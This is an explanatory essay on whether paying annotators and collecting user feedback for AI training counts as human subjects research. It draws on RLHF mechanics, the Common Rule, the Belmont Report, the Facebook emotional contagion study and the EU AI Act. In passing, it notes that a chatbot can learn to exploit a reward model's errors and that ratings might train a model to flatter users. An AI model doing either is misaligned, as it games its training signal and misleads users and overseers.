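# Should collecting human feedback for AI training count as human subjects research?

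## How human feedback is collected and why research on people is reviewed

Human feedback is people's judgment of what an AI model produces, such as which of two answers is better, whether a reply is safe, or what a good answer would have looked like. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay for large numbers of these judgments and train their models on them. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses past judgments to predict which outputs people would prefer, then trains the model to produce outputs like those. The people who supply the judgments are called annotators. They include employees, contractors, and crowdworkers, who take one task at a time through an online platform.

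Rules that long predate language models protect people whom researchers study. In the United States, the main one is a federal policy called the Common Rule, which requires an ethics committee to review many studies before they start. Annotators read texts and answer questions about them, and a company records the answers and learns from them. This is much like taking part in a study, but it is also like a job, and researchers disagree about which set of protections fits.

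### One preference label from start to finish

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, gives a small example of how feedback is collected. A model is prompted to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue, and it gives two answers. In answer A, it attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. In answer B, it attributes the colour to "the way light interacts with the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks A, and the record of that choice is called a preference label.

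Both answers normally come from the model in training or a closely related one. Models differ in how they phrase things, so labels on text from another model or an older version are less useful. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that Llama 2's developers collected preference data in 14 stages. A company that keeps releasing models therefore has reason to keep collecting labels, and the work, unlike a survey, has no natural end date.

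Annotators work from instructions that the developer and vendor agree on beforehand. These are often long documents full of corner cases and priorities, and outsiders rarely see them. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, which explained how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI later deleted the document, but Lambert links to a recovered copy in *Lecture 8*. The same lecture lists as an open question whether annotators follow such instructions or their own values. A label might therefore be evidence of the annotator's own taste or of how the annotator read the company's standard.

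Annotators usually record their choice on a graded scale. On a common five-point version, 1 means that A is much better, 3 is a tie and 5 means that B is much better. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. Before training, developers generally reduce each label to a pair of one chosen and one rejected answer, which discards most of this detail. Llama 2's developers also used the strength of the preference, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing little gain at scale. The chosen answer may still be wrong, because the annotator only judged which of the two was better.

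The developer then checks the quality of the labels. In the textbook's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. In the first weeks, the developer inspects the batches and works with the vendor to narrow the goals and method, expecting to discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model. Often it does not, and Lambert thinks developers likely spend millions of dollars on labels they never use in a final model.

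Labels that survive go into a reward model. This is typically a language model with an extra output layer, so that it returns a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. The link between rewards and human choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a positive strength, and suppose that people choose A with a probability equal to A's share of the two strengths combined. Write each strength as the exponential of a reward, so that rewards can take any value, and divide through by A's strength. The result is

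P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers. Only the gap between them matters. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If people prefer A 70% of the time, the gap is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. A 90% preference means a gap of about 2.2.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen answer. If seven annotators in ten choose A, a gap of zero between the two scores gives an average penalty of 0.69 per label. A gap of 2 gives 0.73, because it is overconfident and the three labels for B incur large penalties. The average is lowest, at 0.61, when the gap is 0.85. Disagreement among annotators is therefore preserved only as a smaller gap. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry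 model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and its formula has no term for who the annotators were or why three of them chose B.

In the final stage, the developer trains the chatbot. The chatbot answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. The training also penalizes the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting version, because the reward model is only a rough proxy for human judgment and the chatbot can learn to exploit its errors. The annotator's click on the sky question now slightly influences answers to prompts that the annotator never saw.

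### Who gives the feedback in 2026

Anthropic still uses crowdworkers. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document on tests and risks that accompanies a release), the company writes that it engages workers through "data work platforms" to select preferences, evaluate safety, and do adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. The card doesn't give the number of workers or their countries.

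Paid expert work has grown fastest in public view. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, contrasts the older gig work of rote labelling with assignments that became more common during 2026, in which professionals review AI-generated work, evaluate answers or demonstrate how they approach a problem. Middlemen such as the start-up Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers, and recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor has 30,000 contractors and says it pays them more than $4 million a day. At that rate, the company pays them nearly $1.5 billion a year. The top hourly rates give a poor picture of who does the work, though. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes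 professionals affected by layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who take on side work, and recent holders of advanced degrees facing a very bad job market.

Josh Dzieza spoke with dozens of these workers for The Verge, in a feature recommended by Longreads and published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), roughly "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". He reports that developers turned from ratings to rubrics, which are detailed lists of criteria for good work in a field, because chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to use. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so developers paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write rubrics for their fields. A grader, often another model, can apply a rubric to many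 answers, so a few hours of one expert's work can guide much more training than a preference label, which covers a single comparison.

One of the workers, pseudonym Katya, had lost a career in content marketing to automation. To join a project she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Several hundred people were writing questions that a user might put to a chatbot, then ideal answers, then the criteria that made the answers ideal. Other workers then reviewed the results. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for, and managers spoke only of "the client". The work stopped after two days, and the client's project was soon cancelled. On her next assignment she graded conversations between a chatbot and real users, many apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English. That job involved both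 the annotators who graded and the users whose conversations they read.

Users also give feedback directly. Chatbots sometimes show two answers and let the user pick the better one, many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and image generators offer several pictures and record which one the user picks. Some companies train on these choices, and others use them only to compare models. Lambert reports that Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, reached about $100 million in annual revenue within roughly eight months of starting to sell these comparisons to companies.

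It is harder to say how much of the judging machines have taken over. AI raters can replace human annotators in the process above, and teams new to RLHF often use no human data because it is so expensive to collect. In mathematics, or wherever code can check that an answer follows an instruction, developers can build preference pairs without a judge. Machine-written text is now the main source of the example answers that models imitate early in training. But Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown, and developers do not publish a figure for rubrics either. People are still needed for tasks that are new to the models, which at the time of Lambert's course meant professional work in fields such as health care and law. The recruitment of doctors and lawyers fits this pattern and suggests that human feedback has moved towards harder material,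 whatever has happened to its share of the total.

### Why committees review research on people

A psychologist at an American university who wanted people to compare pairs of texts would normally send the plan to an ethics committee first, even if the task were identical to an annotator's. These committees exist because some researchers mistreated participants when nobody outside the project had to approve it.

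During the Second World War, physicians and scientists experimented on prisoners in concentration camps. The Nuremberg Code, written during the trials that followed, set standards for judging the experimenters and became the prototype for many later codes. In the United States, the Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972. It misled them about the study and left them untreated, even long after penicillin had become the standard cure. Newspapers exposed the study in 1972. The scandal led to the National Research Act of 1974, which created a commission to identify ethical principles for research on people.

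The commission published the Belmont Report in April 1979, naming it after the conference centre where members had met for four days in 1976. The full text is on the US Department of Health and Human Services website, under the title *Read the Belmont Report*. The report rests on three principles, all of which the Tuskegee study violated. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. In most research, this requires that subjects take part voluntarily and with adequate information. The commission gave prisoners as a hard case, because they should be free to volunteer but may be subtly coerced by prison conditions. Beneficence, which the commission treated as an obligation rather than a kindness, means doing no harm, maximising possible benefits and minimising possible harms. Justice concerns who carries the burdens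 of research and who receives its benefits.

Feedback work is very different from the Tuskegee study, but the principles still raise questions about it. McKee (2023) applies them to AI in *Human Participants in AI Research*. McKee observes that many people may not want to help build new AI systems, so researchers should tell them what they are joining and let them decide. Katya could not have made that decision because she never learned the client's name. McKee also asks when it is ethical to recruit people to train the models that will replace them, and what protection a developer owes to people who read disturbing material to make a product safer for the public. An employer could face all of these questions without doing any research, which is one reason the principles alone cannot settle whether research rules should apply.

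The principles became the basis of binding rules in 1991, when the health department and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule for research that they support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule stayed almost unchanged until January 2017, when the agencies issued a major revision known as the 2018 Requirements. They later put off the general compliance date to January 2019. The agencies were responding to the growing number of medical studies that used stored health data and banked tissue and never involved meeting a patient. The overview raises AI as an open issue because researchers may use private records to develop AI and because AI may make it easier to work out whose records they are, but it does not mention annotators.

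Under the Common Rule, the reviewing committee is an institutional review board, or IRB. It has at least five members, including someone from outside the institution and someone whose main concerns are not scientific. Investigators submit a protocol, the written plan of the study. The board considers the risks and benefits, how the investigators will choose subjects, and the consent process, which must explain the study's purpose, procedures, risks and benefits. The board can approve the plan, require changes or reject it. It may also waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. Several categories of low-risk research are exempt from most of these requirements.

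Researchers disagree about whether annotators belong in this system. McKee cites earlier work that calls their status "a gray area that is open to interpretation". The Association for Computational Linguistics, a scholarly society for language technology, lists human annotators separately from human subjects in its checklist for responsible research. Sloane and colleagues, by contrast, describe contributions like those of annotators as "participation as work", which McKee interprets as giving researchers who use crowdsourcing particular ethical responsibilities. McKee sees a strong case for counting crowdworkers as participants, because the added oversight could protect their wellbeing. These positions are partly compatible, since a checklist can sort people into legal categories without settling what they are owed.

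The question is therefore both whether the present rules cover feedback collection and whether they should, given what ethics review could do for annotators that labour law does not. Whether they already do depends on how the Common Rule defines research and human subjects and on which organisations it binds.

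## When training or testing an AI model counts as research

The Common Rule applies to a project only if the project is research and involves human subjects. Whether feedback collection is research depends on the project's method and purpose, and it can be research even if the annotators are not its human subjects.

### The wording of the definition

The current definition of research, in the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) from the US health department (HHS), is "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Development work, testing and evaluation can all be part of such an investigation. A project that meets this definition is research even if the organisation running it calls it something else, such as engineering.

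The same text excludes four kinds of activity: journalism and scholarship about particular people (such as biography), public health surveillance, criminal investigation, and authorised operations in support of intelligence, defence or national security. Product development is not one of them. A commercial labelling project therefore falls outside the definition only if it does not meet the general criteria for research, and the regulation does not define "systematic investigation" or "generalizable knowledge".

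Universities have had to work out for themselves what counts as research. California State University San Marcos's *Guidelines for Defining Systematic Investigation and Generalizable Knowledge* require a project to try to answer a research question, collect data in an organised and consistent way, and analyse them. Feedback projects easily meet the collection and analysis requirements because they use written instructions, fixed scales and reward models.

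It is less clear that there is a research question. Millersville University's *Does my project meet the Federal definition of research?* sets a stricter standard, requiring a focused, well-defined problem that is grounded in theory and informed by other people's findings. The goal "make the next version more helpful" hardly meets that standard. Academic work on AI can also fail to meet it. Kaushik, Lipton and London point out in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that machine learning researchers often collect data in an open-ended way and work out their questions during the analysis.

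The words "designed to" refer to a project's purpose when it began, so a failed experiment is still research. An engineer who notices a surprising pattern in old customer data may start doing research at that point, but this doesn't change why the company collected the data. A project can also have two purposes. According to guidance from the HHS Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which administers the Common Rule, a project may be research if a hospital tries an untested treatment partly to improve care and partly to establish how well the treatment works. By the same reasoning, a company may be doing research if it wants both to improve its chatbot and to learn whether a new training method works in general.

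Institutions interpret "generalizable knowledge" differently, and the difference matters for commercial AI. *QA/QI vs. Research* (2026), a guide for staff at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), explains the phrase as knowledge that goes beyond the institution running the project. Millersville University expects the findings to add to a scientific discipline or other scholarly field. Suppose a developer discovers that a thousand labels from specialists improve a model more than ten thousand from generalists, and keeps this secret. The finding probably holds for other companies' models, which seems to be enough for NIH, but it would not meet Millersville's definition because a trade secret adds nothing to a scholarly field.

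### Improving a product, and publishing the results

Hospitals faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. They constantly measure their own performance and change their procedures, and much of this looks like research. HHS's guidance gives the example of several hospitals that adopt a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors, then check patients' charts to see whether errors fell. This is quality improvement and needs no IRB review, because the hospitals are applying existing knowledge and checking that it worked.

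NIH makes much the same distinction between quality improvement, which measures a local process against accepted standards, and research, which tests a hypothesis and aims to learn something that applies elsewhere. NIH decides case by case, but it considers a project research whenever the project deliberately gives an intervention to some patients or providers and not to others, or aims to develop a new standard of care or benchmark. The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Research Policy Term Definition* says more simply that an activity designed to improve internal practices is not research.

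An AI developer could apply this reasoning to much of its feedback work. If annotators check that a new release refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the previous one did, the company is measuring the product against a standard it already uses. The comparison is weaker when the company trains a model by a method nobody has tried. A chatbot sold to the public is also not an "internal practice" in quite the way a hospital's prescription procedure is.

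HHS doesn't consider an intent to publish enough to make a project research. People publish accounts of work that isn't research because others may find them interesting, and a project can be research even if nobody plans to publish it. NIH likewise allows staff to publish quality improvement results without IRB review, provided they make clear what kind of project it was. Loyola University does use publication as part of its test. Under its guidance, quoted by Kaushik and colleagues, a project counts as research with human subjects if the data will be presented or published and the project involves interaction with participants or access to their private information. Such a test could treat similar university and company projects differently, because universities publish and companies often don't.

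Publication is also a poor test of whether a project is research. Under that test, two annotators could read the same disturbing text for the same pay, but only the one whose employer later wrote a paper would have taken part in research. Companies could also avoid review by keeping their results secret.

### SACHRP's comparison with diagnostic tests

*IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) deals directly with AI training. It comes from SACHRP, a committee that advised the US health secretary on research protections until its termination in 2025. The committee thought data collection "comfortably fits" the definition of research when it is part of an explicit research proposal. When a hospital or social network gathers data for its own reasons, the collection isn't research, and later studies of those data are often exempt from most of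 the rules.

The harder case is data collected only to train an algorithm or to validate it (check how well it performs). Some people had argued that this work does not aim at generalizable knowledge, and SACHRP agreed for algorithms that their makers will use only on the original dataset. For example, a museum might pay people to label some photographs in its archive, train a program on the labels, and use it to sort only that archive.

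SACHRP compared developing an AI tool for a wider community, or for data that do not exist yet, to developing a diagnostic test. The makers of a blood test must develop it with samples from some people before they can offer it to everyone, and those people are research participants. The committee concluded that developing such an AI tool should have "the same degree of regulatory oversight" as developing a diagnostic test. This argument does not appear in an earlier version of the opinion, which HHS published with an approval date of July 2022.

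A commercial chatbot is clearly on the diagnostic side of SACHRP's line, because it is trained to answer prompts beyond those in its training data. The comparison also fits because developers use preferences from a limited group of annotators to predict what a much larger public will like, which is close to sampling a population. The resemblance is weaker when a lawyer writes a rubric for grading contracts, since the developer wants the lawyer's expertise and isn't trying to learn what lawyers are like.

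But under this comparison, spam filters and traffic predictions would also count as research, because almost every machine learning product is meant for use on new data. The exception for algorithms used only on their original dataset would cover almost nothing. The comparison also leaves out the difference between making a tool and producing knowledge. The maker of a blood test needs evidence of how accurate the test is in a given group of patients, and others can rely on that finding. A chatbot developer can sell a model that works well without establishing anything about why it works or for whom.

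Diagnostic tests are also subject to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. Under the FDA definition that UTMB quotes, using a device to evaluate its safety and effectiveness is research if the results will go to the FDA, or be available for its inspection, in support of an application. Generalizable knowledge isn't part of this definition. Some of the oversight that SACHRP had in mind therefore comes from medical product regulation, which has no equivalent for a general chatbot. The comparison with diagnostic tests is more persuasive as an argument for giving AI development similar oversight than as an interpretation of what "research" currently means.

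The opinion was only advice, because SACHRP could make recommendations to the secretary but couldn't amend the rule or bind IRBs. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* describes a possible revision of the rule, with clearer terminology and more exemptions for low-risk research. The entry does not mention AI training.

### Four cases

Suppose a company collects 50,000 preference labels, trains the next version of its chatbot on them, and publishes nothing. Under the usual distinction between research and product improvement, this is probably not research, because the company's aim is a better model. SACHRP's reasoning supports calling it research, because the model is meant for new users and new prompts. The answer could also change if the company split the annotators into two groups with different instructions to learn which instructions produce better labels in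 general. That would be an experiment, even if the company kept the results secret.

Suppose the company describes the same run in a paper. If it decided to write the paper after collecting the labels, it still collected them to improve a product. A system card that reports how the company trained and tested one release can be this kind of account. Many technical papers go further and present evidence that a method improves models generally. If the company planned such a paper from the start, it collected the labels at least partly to support a general claim, and the project fits the definition of research quite well. A reviewer would have difficulty telling these cases apart, because both papers may describe identical labelling work and the plans that distinguish them are internal to the company.

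The case for calling the work research is strongest when an organisation collects labels to release them as a dataset. It may have no hypothesis, but it wants others to produce knowledge from the data, and the definition covers work designed to "contribute to" such knowledge. Kaushik and colleagues describe several datasets that researchers collected and released this way, with crowdworkers' names replaced by anonymous identifiers. Geva and colleagues later used such datasets to train models that predicted which crowdworker had written a given text. Reviewers at the time of collection might not have anticipated that question, and the later team never interacted with the workers. Kaushik and colleagues call this a loophole, because a single team that both collected the data and trained the models would have needed IRB review.

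The last case is an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives some users one version of a product and other users another, then compares what they do. Read literally, NIH's guide would count all such tests as research, since they deliberately give an intervention to some people and not to others. But NIH wrote the guide for clinical work, where the random choice may decide a patient's treatment. A chatbot company that tests two versions to decide which to release learns something about those versions, and perhaps nothing that would interest anyone else. If it tests whether warmer replies make lonely people rely on chatbots more, it is studying a question in psychology, and the answer is just as general if the company also uses it to improve the product.

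Users usually know nothing about either test. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, platforms do not ask users for consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them that a test is happening. The article considers the risk minimal in most cases, because the tests usually compare messages or formats, but recommends more control over the platform where a test is deceptive or the topic is sensitive. It also cites work by Meyer and colleagues on what they call the "A/B illusion", in which people tend to object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. A company may therefore attract less criticism for changing its chatbot for all users without a test than for testing which version is better. This is a good reason not to treat randomisation itself as the harm.

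### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The best-known dispute about research on product users began with an A/B test that Facebook ran from 11 to 18 January 2012. Adam Kramer of Facebook designed the experiment with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University to find out whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts. The editor of the journal PNAS later published a rare notice about it, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014).

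The experiment covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words, so the researchers did not read the posts. For some users, Facebook then hid some of their friends' positive posts from the News Feed, the main page where people saw friends' posts. For others, it hid some of the negative ones. Each time a user viewed the feed, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number. The posts stayed on the friends' own pages.

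Each group had its own control group, and Facebook removed posts at random from the control users' feeds. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts, so hiding 10% of positive posts meant hiding about 4.7% of all posts, and Facebook hid the same share from the matching control group. The researchers needed these control groups to separate the effect of seeing fewer positive posts from the effect of seeing fewer posts overall.

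The effects on mood were tiny. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in users' own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had opposite effects of similar size. The effect on how much people wrote was larger. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, which mattered to Facebook commercially. The paper describes the experiment both as a test of a scientific hypothesis and as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, which makes it a clear example of a project with two purposes.

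After the paper appeared in June 2014, researchers and the press objected strongly. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the digital social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, the two main complaints were that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics.

Cornell's IRB had decided that the project fell outside the university's programme for protecting research participants, because Facebook had conducted the experiment "for internal purposes". Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) adds that the academics received only anonymised data, which exempted them from review. The Retraction Watch article quotes Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, as presuming that the data already existed when the researchers applied to the board.

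This reasoning is easier to defend for the analysis than for the experiment as a whole. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research, but only Kramer with carrying it out and analysing the data. If the Cornell authors helped to design the experiment before it ran, they did more than study an existing dataset. "Internal purposes" is also a weak reason to say the work was not research, because the paper reported a general finding about human emotions. The stronger legal point is that the Common Rule did not bind Facebook, a private company spending its own money. According to The Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014), a post on a law professor's blog, Cornell had promised in its most recent agreement with the government to follow the rule only for federally funded research.

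In July 2014, Verma wrote that PNAS requires authors to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook had no duty to do so when it collected the data, and nothing in the rule prevented the authors from using the data. The editors had therefore considered it appropriate to publish the paper. Verma still found it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and of letting participants opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

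### Thumbs-up buttons, side-by-side choices and terms of service

Chatbot users also give feedback in more visible ways. A thumbs-up button is like a customer satisfaction card. The company learns which answers pleased people and adjusts its product, and on the ordinary reading this isn't research. The same is true when users choose the better of two chatbot answers, if the company uses the choices only to train or select its own models. A public comparison site such as Arena comes closer to research, because its votes produce rankings that are supposed to show how models compare for people in general.

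Kinds of feedback differ in how much users know and control. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button chooses to send a rating, and someone shown two answers can tell that the company wants them to pick one. Users in a hidden A/B test cannot decline. Even users who see the buttons don't know what happens to their ratings afterward, including that the ratings might train a model to flatter them.

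The Facebook paper argued that every user had agreed to the company's Data Use Policy when joining and that this amounted to informed consent. But Social Science Space noted doubts about whether the terms that allowed research were in force during the experiment. The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014) identifies the policy at the time as the September 2011 version, while the policy that readers could consult in 2014 dated from November 2013.

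Adding the clause earlier would not have solved the problem. Informed consent under the Common Rule has to explain the particular study, and a sentence in general terms of service that mentions "research" does not. It may give a company permission to use the data, but a user who accepts it would not know that someone might hide friends' cheerful posts for a week. The same is true of a chatbot user who agrees that conversations may help to "improve our services": they would not know what study they might be part of.

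An IRB might have waived the consent requirement and let the experiment proceed, given how small the average effects were. It might still have asked whether the effects were stronger for users who were already depressed. It could also have required Facebook to tell people afterwards, since HHS's guidance provides for giving subjects more information after a study where appropriate. Review could have given users more protection without requiring a warning beforehand that would have spoiled the experiment.

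### Consent to real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains consent rules that apply to companies regardless of who funds the work. Article 60 allows providers to test certain AI systems on people in real-world conditions before putting the systems on the market. Under Article 61, participants must generally give informed consent first. The provider must explain the test's aims, conditions and expected duration, and the right to refuse or leave at any time. It must also explain how participants can ask it to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them, and keep a dated record of their consent. These requirements are much closer to consent in research than to ticking a box when opening an account.

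These rules rarely apply to chatbot feedback. Article 60 covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, grading students and law enforcement. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because people chat with it. The Act also defines real-world testing as temporary testing that gathers data and checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements. This excludes a permanent thumbs-up button on a released product and an ordinary A/B test between two released versions. But a company that tried out an unreleased chatbot for screening job applicants would normally need the applicants' consent.

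Under the Act's timetable, Articles 60 and 61 apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for the uses in Annex III until December 2027 at the latest, but not the consent rules for testing.

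## When an annotator is a human subject

A feedback project can be research and still fall outside the Common Rule, because the rule protects only human subjects. An annotator who marks nouns and verbs for a university study is probably not a human subject, but one whose own tastes the study is meant to measure may well be. Ethics boards give conflicting guidance about annotators of the second kind.

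### The definition and its two conditions

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject, at 45 CFR 46.102(e)(1), as "a living individual about whom an investigator (whether professional or student) conducting research" does at least one of two things:

- (i) gets information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses them; or
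- (ii) obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information or identifiable samples.

An intervention is a physical procedure, such as drawing blood, or a change that researchers make to a person or their surroundings for the study. The University of Washington's *WORKSHEET Human Subjects Research Determination* (2025), which helps researchers decide whether they need IRB review, also counts psychological and emotional manipulations and changes to a person's virtual environment as interventions. Showing two groups of annotators different screens to compare their work would therefore be an intervention. An interaction requires only communication or personal contact between investigator and subject. In *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), a study of crowdsourcing in language technology research, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues conclude that researchers interact with crowdworkers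 when they publish a task on a platform.

UC Santa Cruz's *Human Research Protections Program (IRB) Definitions* says that private information covers behaviour that people can reasonably expect nobody to observe or record. It also covers information that they gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical or school record. The information is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or can readily find out. If a researcher studied stored chatbot conversations that included users' names, the users could therefore be human subjects even if nobody on the project had ever contacted them.

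Annotation easily meets most of condition (i). Kaushik and colleagues sort research by whether researchers intervene or only interact with people, and by whether they analyse the information or only use it. A randomised trial of ways to organise crowdwork involves intervention and analysis, the narrowest category. Asking a crowd to label a training set involves interaction and use, the broadest category.

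Since labelling always involves some contact and researchers always use the labels, most cases depend on the words "about whom". The information has to be about the annotator, not just from them. It can be about the annotator even if the researchers have no interest in that particular person. In a study of how a drug affects blood pressure, for example, each reading is about one patient, although the researchers want to know about everyone with the disease.

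### Clear cases

Kaushik and colleagues regard crowdworkers as clearly human subjects when researchers study their behavior. Their examples include an experiment by Kaushik and other collaborators on building datasets of questions and answers. Some workers read a passage and wrote five questions about it, at $0.15 per question. Others tried to write questions that an existing model would answer incorrectly, and earned another $0.15 for each success. The researchers trained models on both sets of questions, but they also compared the sets to learn how each arrangement affected what workers wrote.

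In another example, Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea asked each worker for seven true statements and seven plausible lies, collected the workers' ages and genders, and analysed how deception varied with both. Hayati and colleagues put workers in pairs, had one recommend a film to the other, and studied which ways of recommending it succeeded. They then used the findings to train dialogue systems. The researchers were still studying these workers, even though they also planned to train a model.

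At least one ethics board seems to disagree about experiments on data collection. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's IRB confirmed that building language datasets with crowdworkers, including experiments on collection methods, is "exempt from their oversight". "Exempt" could mean that the board saw no human subjects in this work or that it put the work in a low-risk category. Either way, researchers at that university could run such experiments without the board review that Kaushik and colleagues think they should have.

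Part-of-speech tagging is the clearest case in which annotators are not human subjects. Hovy and colleagues had crowdworkers mark the grammatical role of words, then trained models to predict the roles in new text. The tags describe sentences. Researchers in such a project also hold some information about the workers, if only to pay them, but they don't analyse it to reach their findings.

### The symmetry argument

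Kaushik and colleagues argue that crowdworkers who do this kind of labelling are extra labour for the research team. The core of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If either a researcher or a crowdworker could do a task, its status should depend on the features of the task and not on who does it.
2. Researchers who label their own data are not subjects in their own study.
3. So crowdworkers who do the same labelling are not subjects either.

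The swap in the symmetry premise happens in practice, since some researchers pay crowdworkers for annotation work that others do themselves. DeYoung and colleagues paid crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justified a label, while Zaidan and colleagues did their own highlighting. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowdworkers to make the smallest edits that would change a text's label, and Gardner and colleagues later made such edits themselves.

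Symmetry shows only that the researcher and the crowdworker have the same status, so both could still be subjects. Kaushik and colleagues rule this out partly by appealing to the intuition that a researcher tagging verbs isn't experimenting on anyone. They explain that the tags help to make research tools, such as a training set, and are not the evidence that researchers analyse to reach a conclusion.

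Kaushik and colleagues also warn against treating anyone who gives an investigator useful information as a human subject, whatever the information is about. Members of research teams exchange such information all day, so all of them would be subjects, in medicine and social science as much as in AI. Kaushik and colleagues call this consequence "absurd". A technician who reported a freezer's temperature, for example, would need the same protections as a patient in a drug trial.

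The symmetry premise can withstand the objection that crowdworkers and researchers have very different contracts, and that the law often treats two people differently for doing the same work. Kaushik and colleagues reply that a contract can change what a worker is entitled to without changing whether the activity is work or research. This seems right, because a part-of-speech tag gives the same information about a sentence whether a crowdworker or a researcher assigned it.

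The premise needs a careful account of what makes two tasks the same. The University of Washington gives the example of a researcher who asks people how their hospital responds to breaches of confidentiality. The answers are about the people who give them if the researcher wants to learn how many employees know the correct procedure, but not if the researcher only wants to learn what the hospital's procedures are. Similarly, an annotator could tag the same sentence for a training set or for a study of how accurately people tag. A researcher who tagged sentences for the accuracy study would be a subject too, so symmetry holds in both projects, but the task on the screen is not enough to determine the annotator's status.

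The symmetry argument also leaves out a difference in what the researcher and the annotator know. The researcher knows what the study is for and can change it, while an annotator like Katya may not know who the client is. This difference isn't part of the definition of a human subject, so it doesn't count against the argument as a reading of the rule. It does limit the argument's ethical force, since ignorance of a project's purpose is one of the main problems that informed consent addresses. Kaushik and colleagues accept that workers outside the definition can still be at risk, and look to employment and workplace safety rules to protect those workers.

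The premise about researchers who label their own data is convincing for tags and highlighting, which have more or less correct answers, but it is not true of every task. People sometimes experiment on themselves, and Kaushik and colleagues agree that such people are both researcher and subject. The premise therefore has to be checked for each kind of label.

The warning about research teams is an objection only to a reading that ignores the word "about". McKee comes close to such a reading by defining participants as living individuals who "provide or contribute information to researchers". Taken literally, this definition includes the technician at the freezer, although McKee offers it as a basis for ethical guidelines, not as an interpretation of the law. An ethics board could avoid the problem by counting people's opinions as information about them, but not their reports on other things.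 Annotators who state their preferences might then be subjects, but the technician would not.

### When the label is a preference

Shmueli and colleagues call a labelling task subjective if the correct label may depend on the worker's personality, culture, opinions or mood, as when judging whether a post is sarcastic or hateful. They call tasks such as transcribing speech objective, because the correct label doesn't depend on the worker. Preference labelling belongs to their separate category of evaluation, which covers rating, ranking and choosing between texts. They note that these judgments may also reflect the worker's values. Evaluation made up 43% of the crowdsourced tasks in the language technology papers they examined from 2015 to 2020, compared with 34% for labelling and 23% for writing new text.

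Suppose a team has two explanations of why the sky is blue and wants to know which one people prefer. The team could assign part-of-speech tags itself, but here it needs other people's reactions, because its members' choices would show only what they themselves like, and they may have a stake in the result. A researcher who added their own preference to the sample would be contributing data about themselves, just as the annotators were.

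The researcher and the annotator therefore still have the same status, but the premise that researchers who do the task are not subjects is false. This symmetry instead suggests that both are subjects, provided that the project is research and aims to record what people like.

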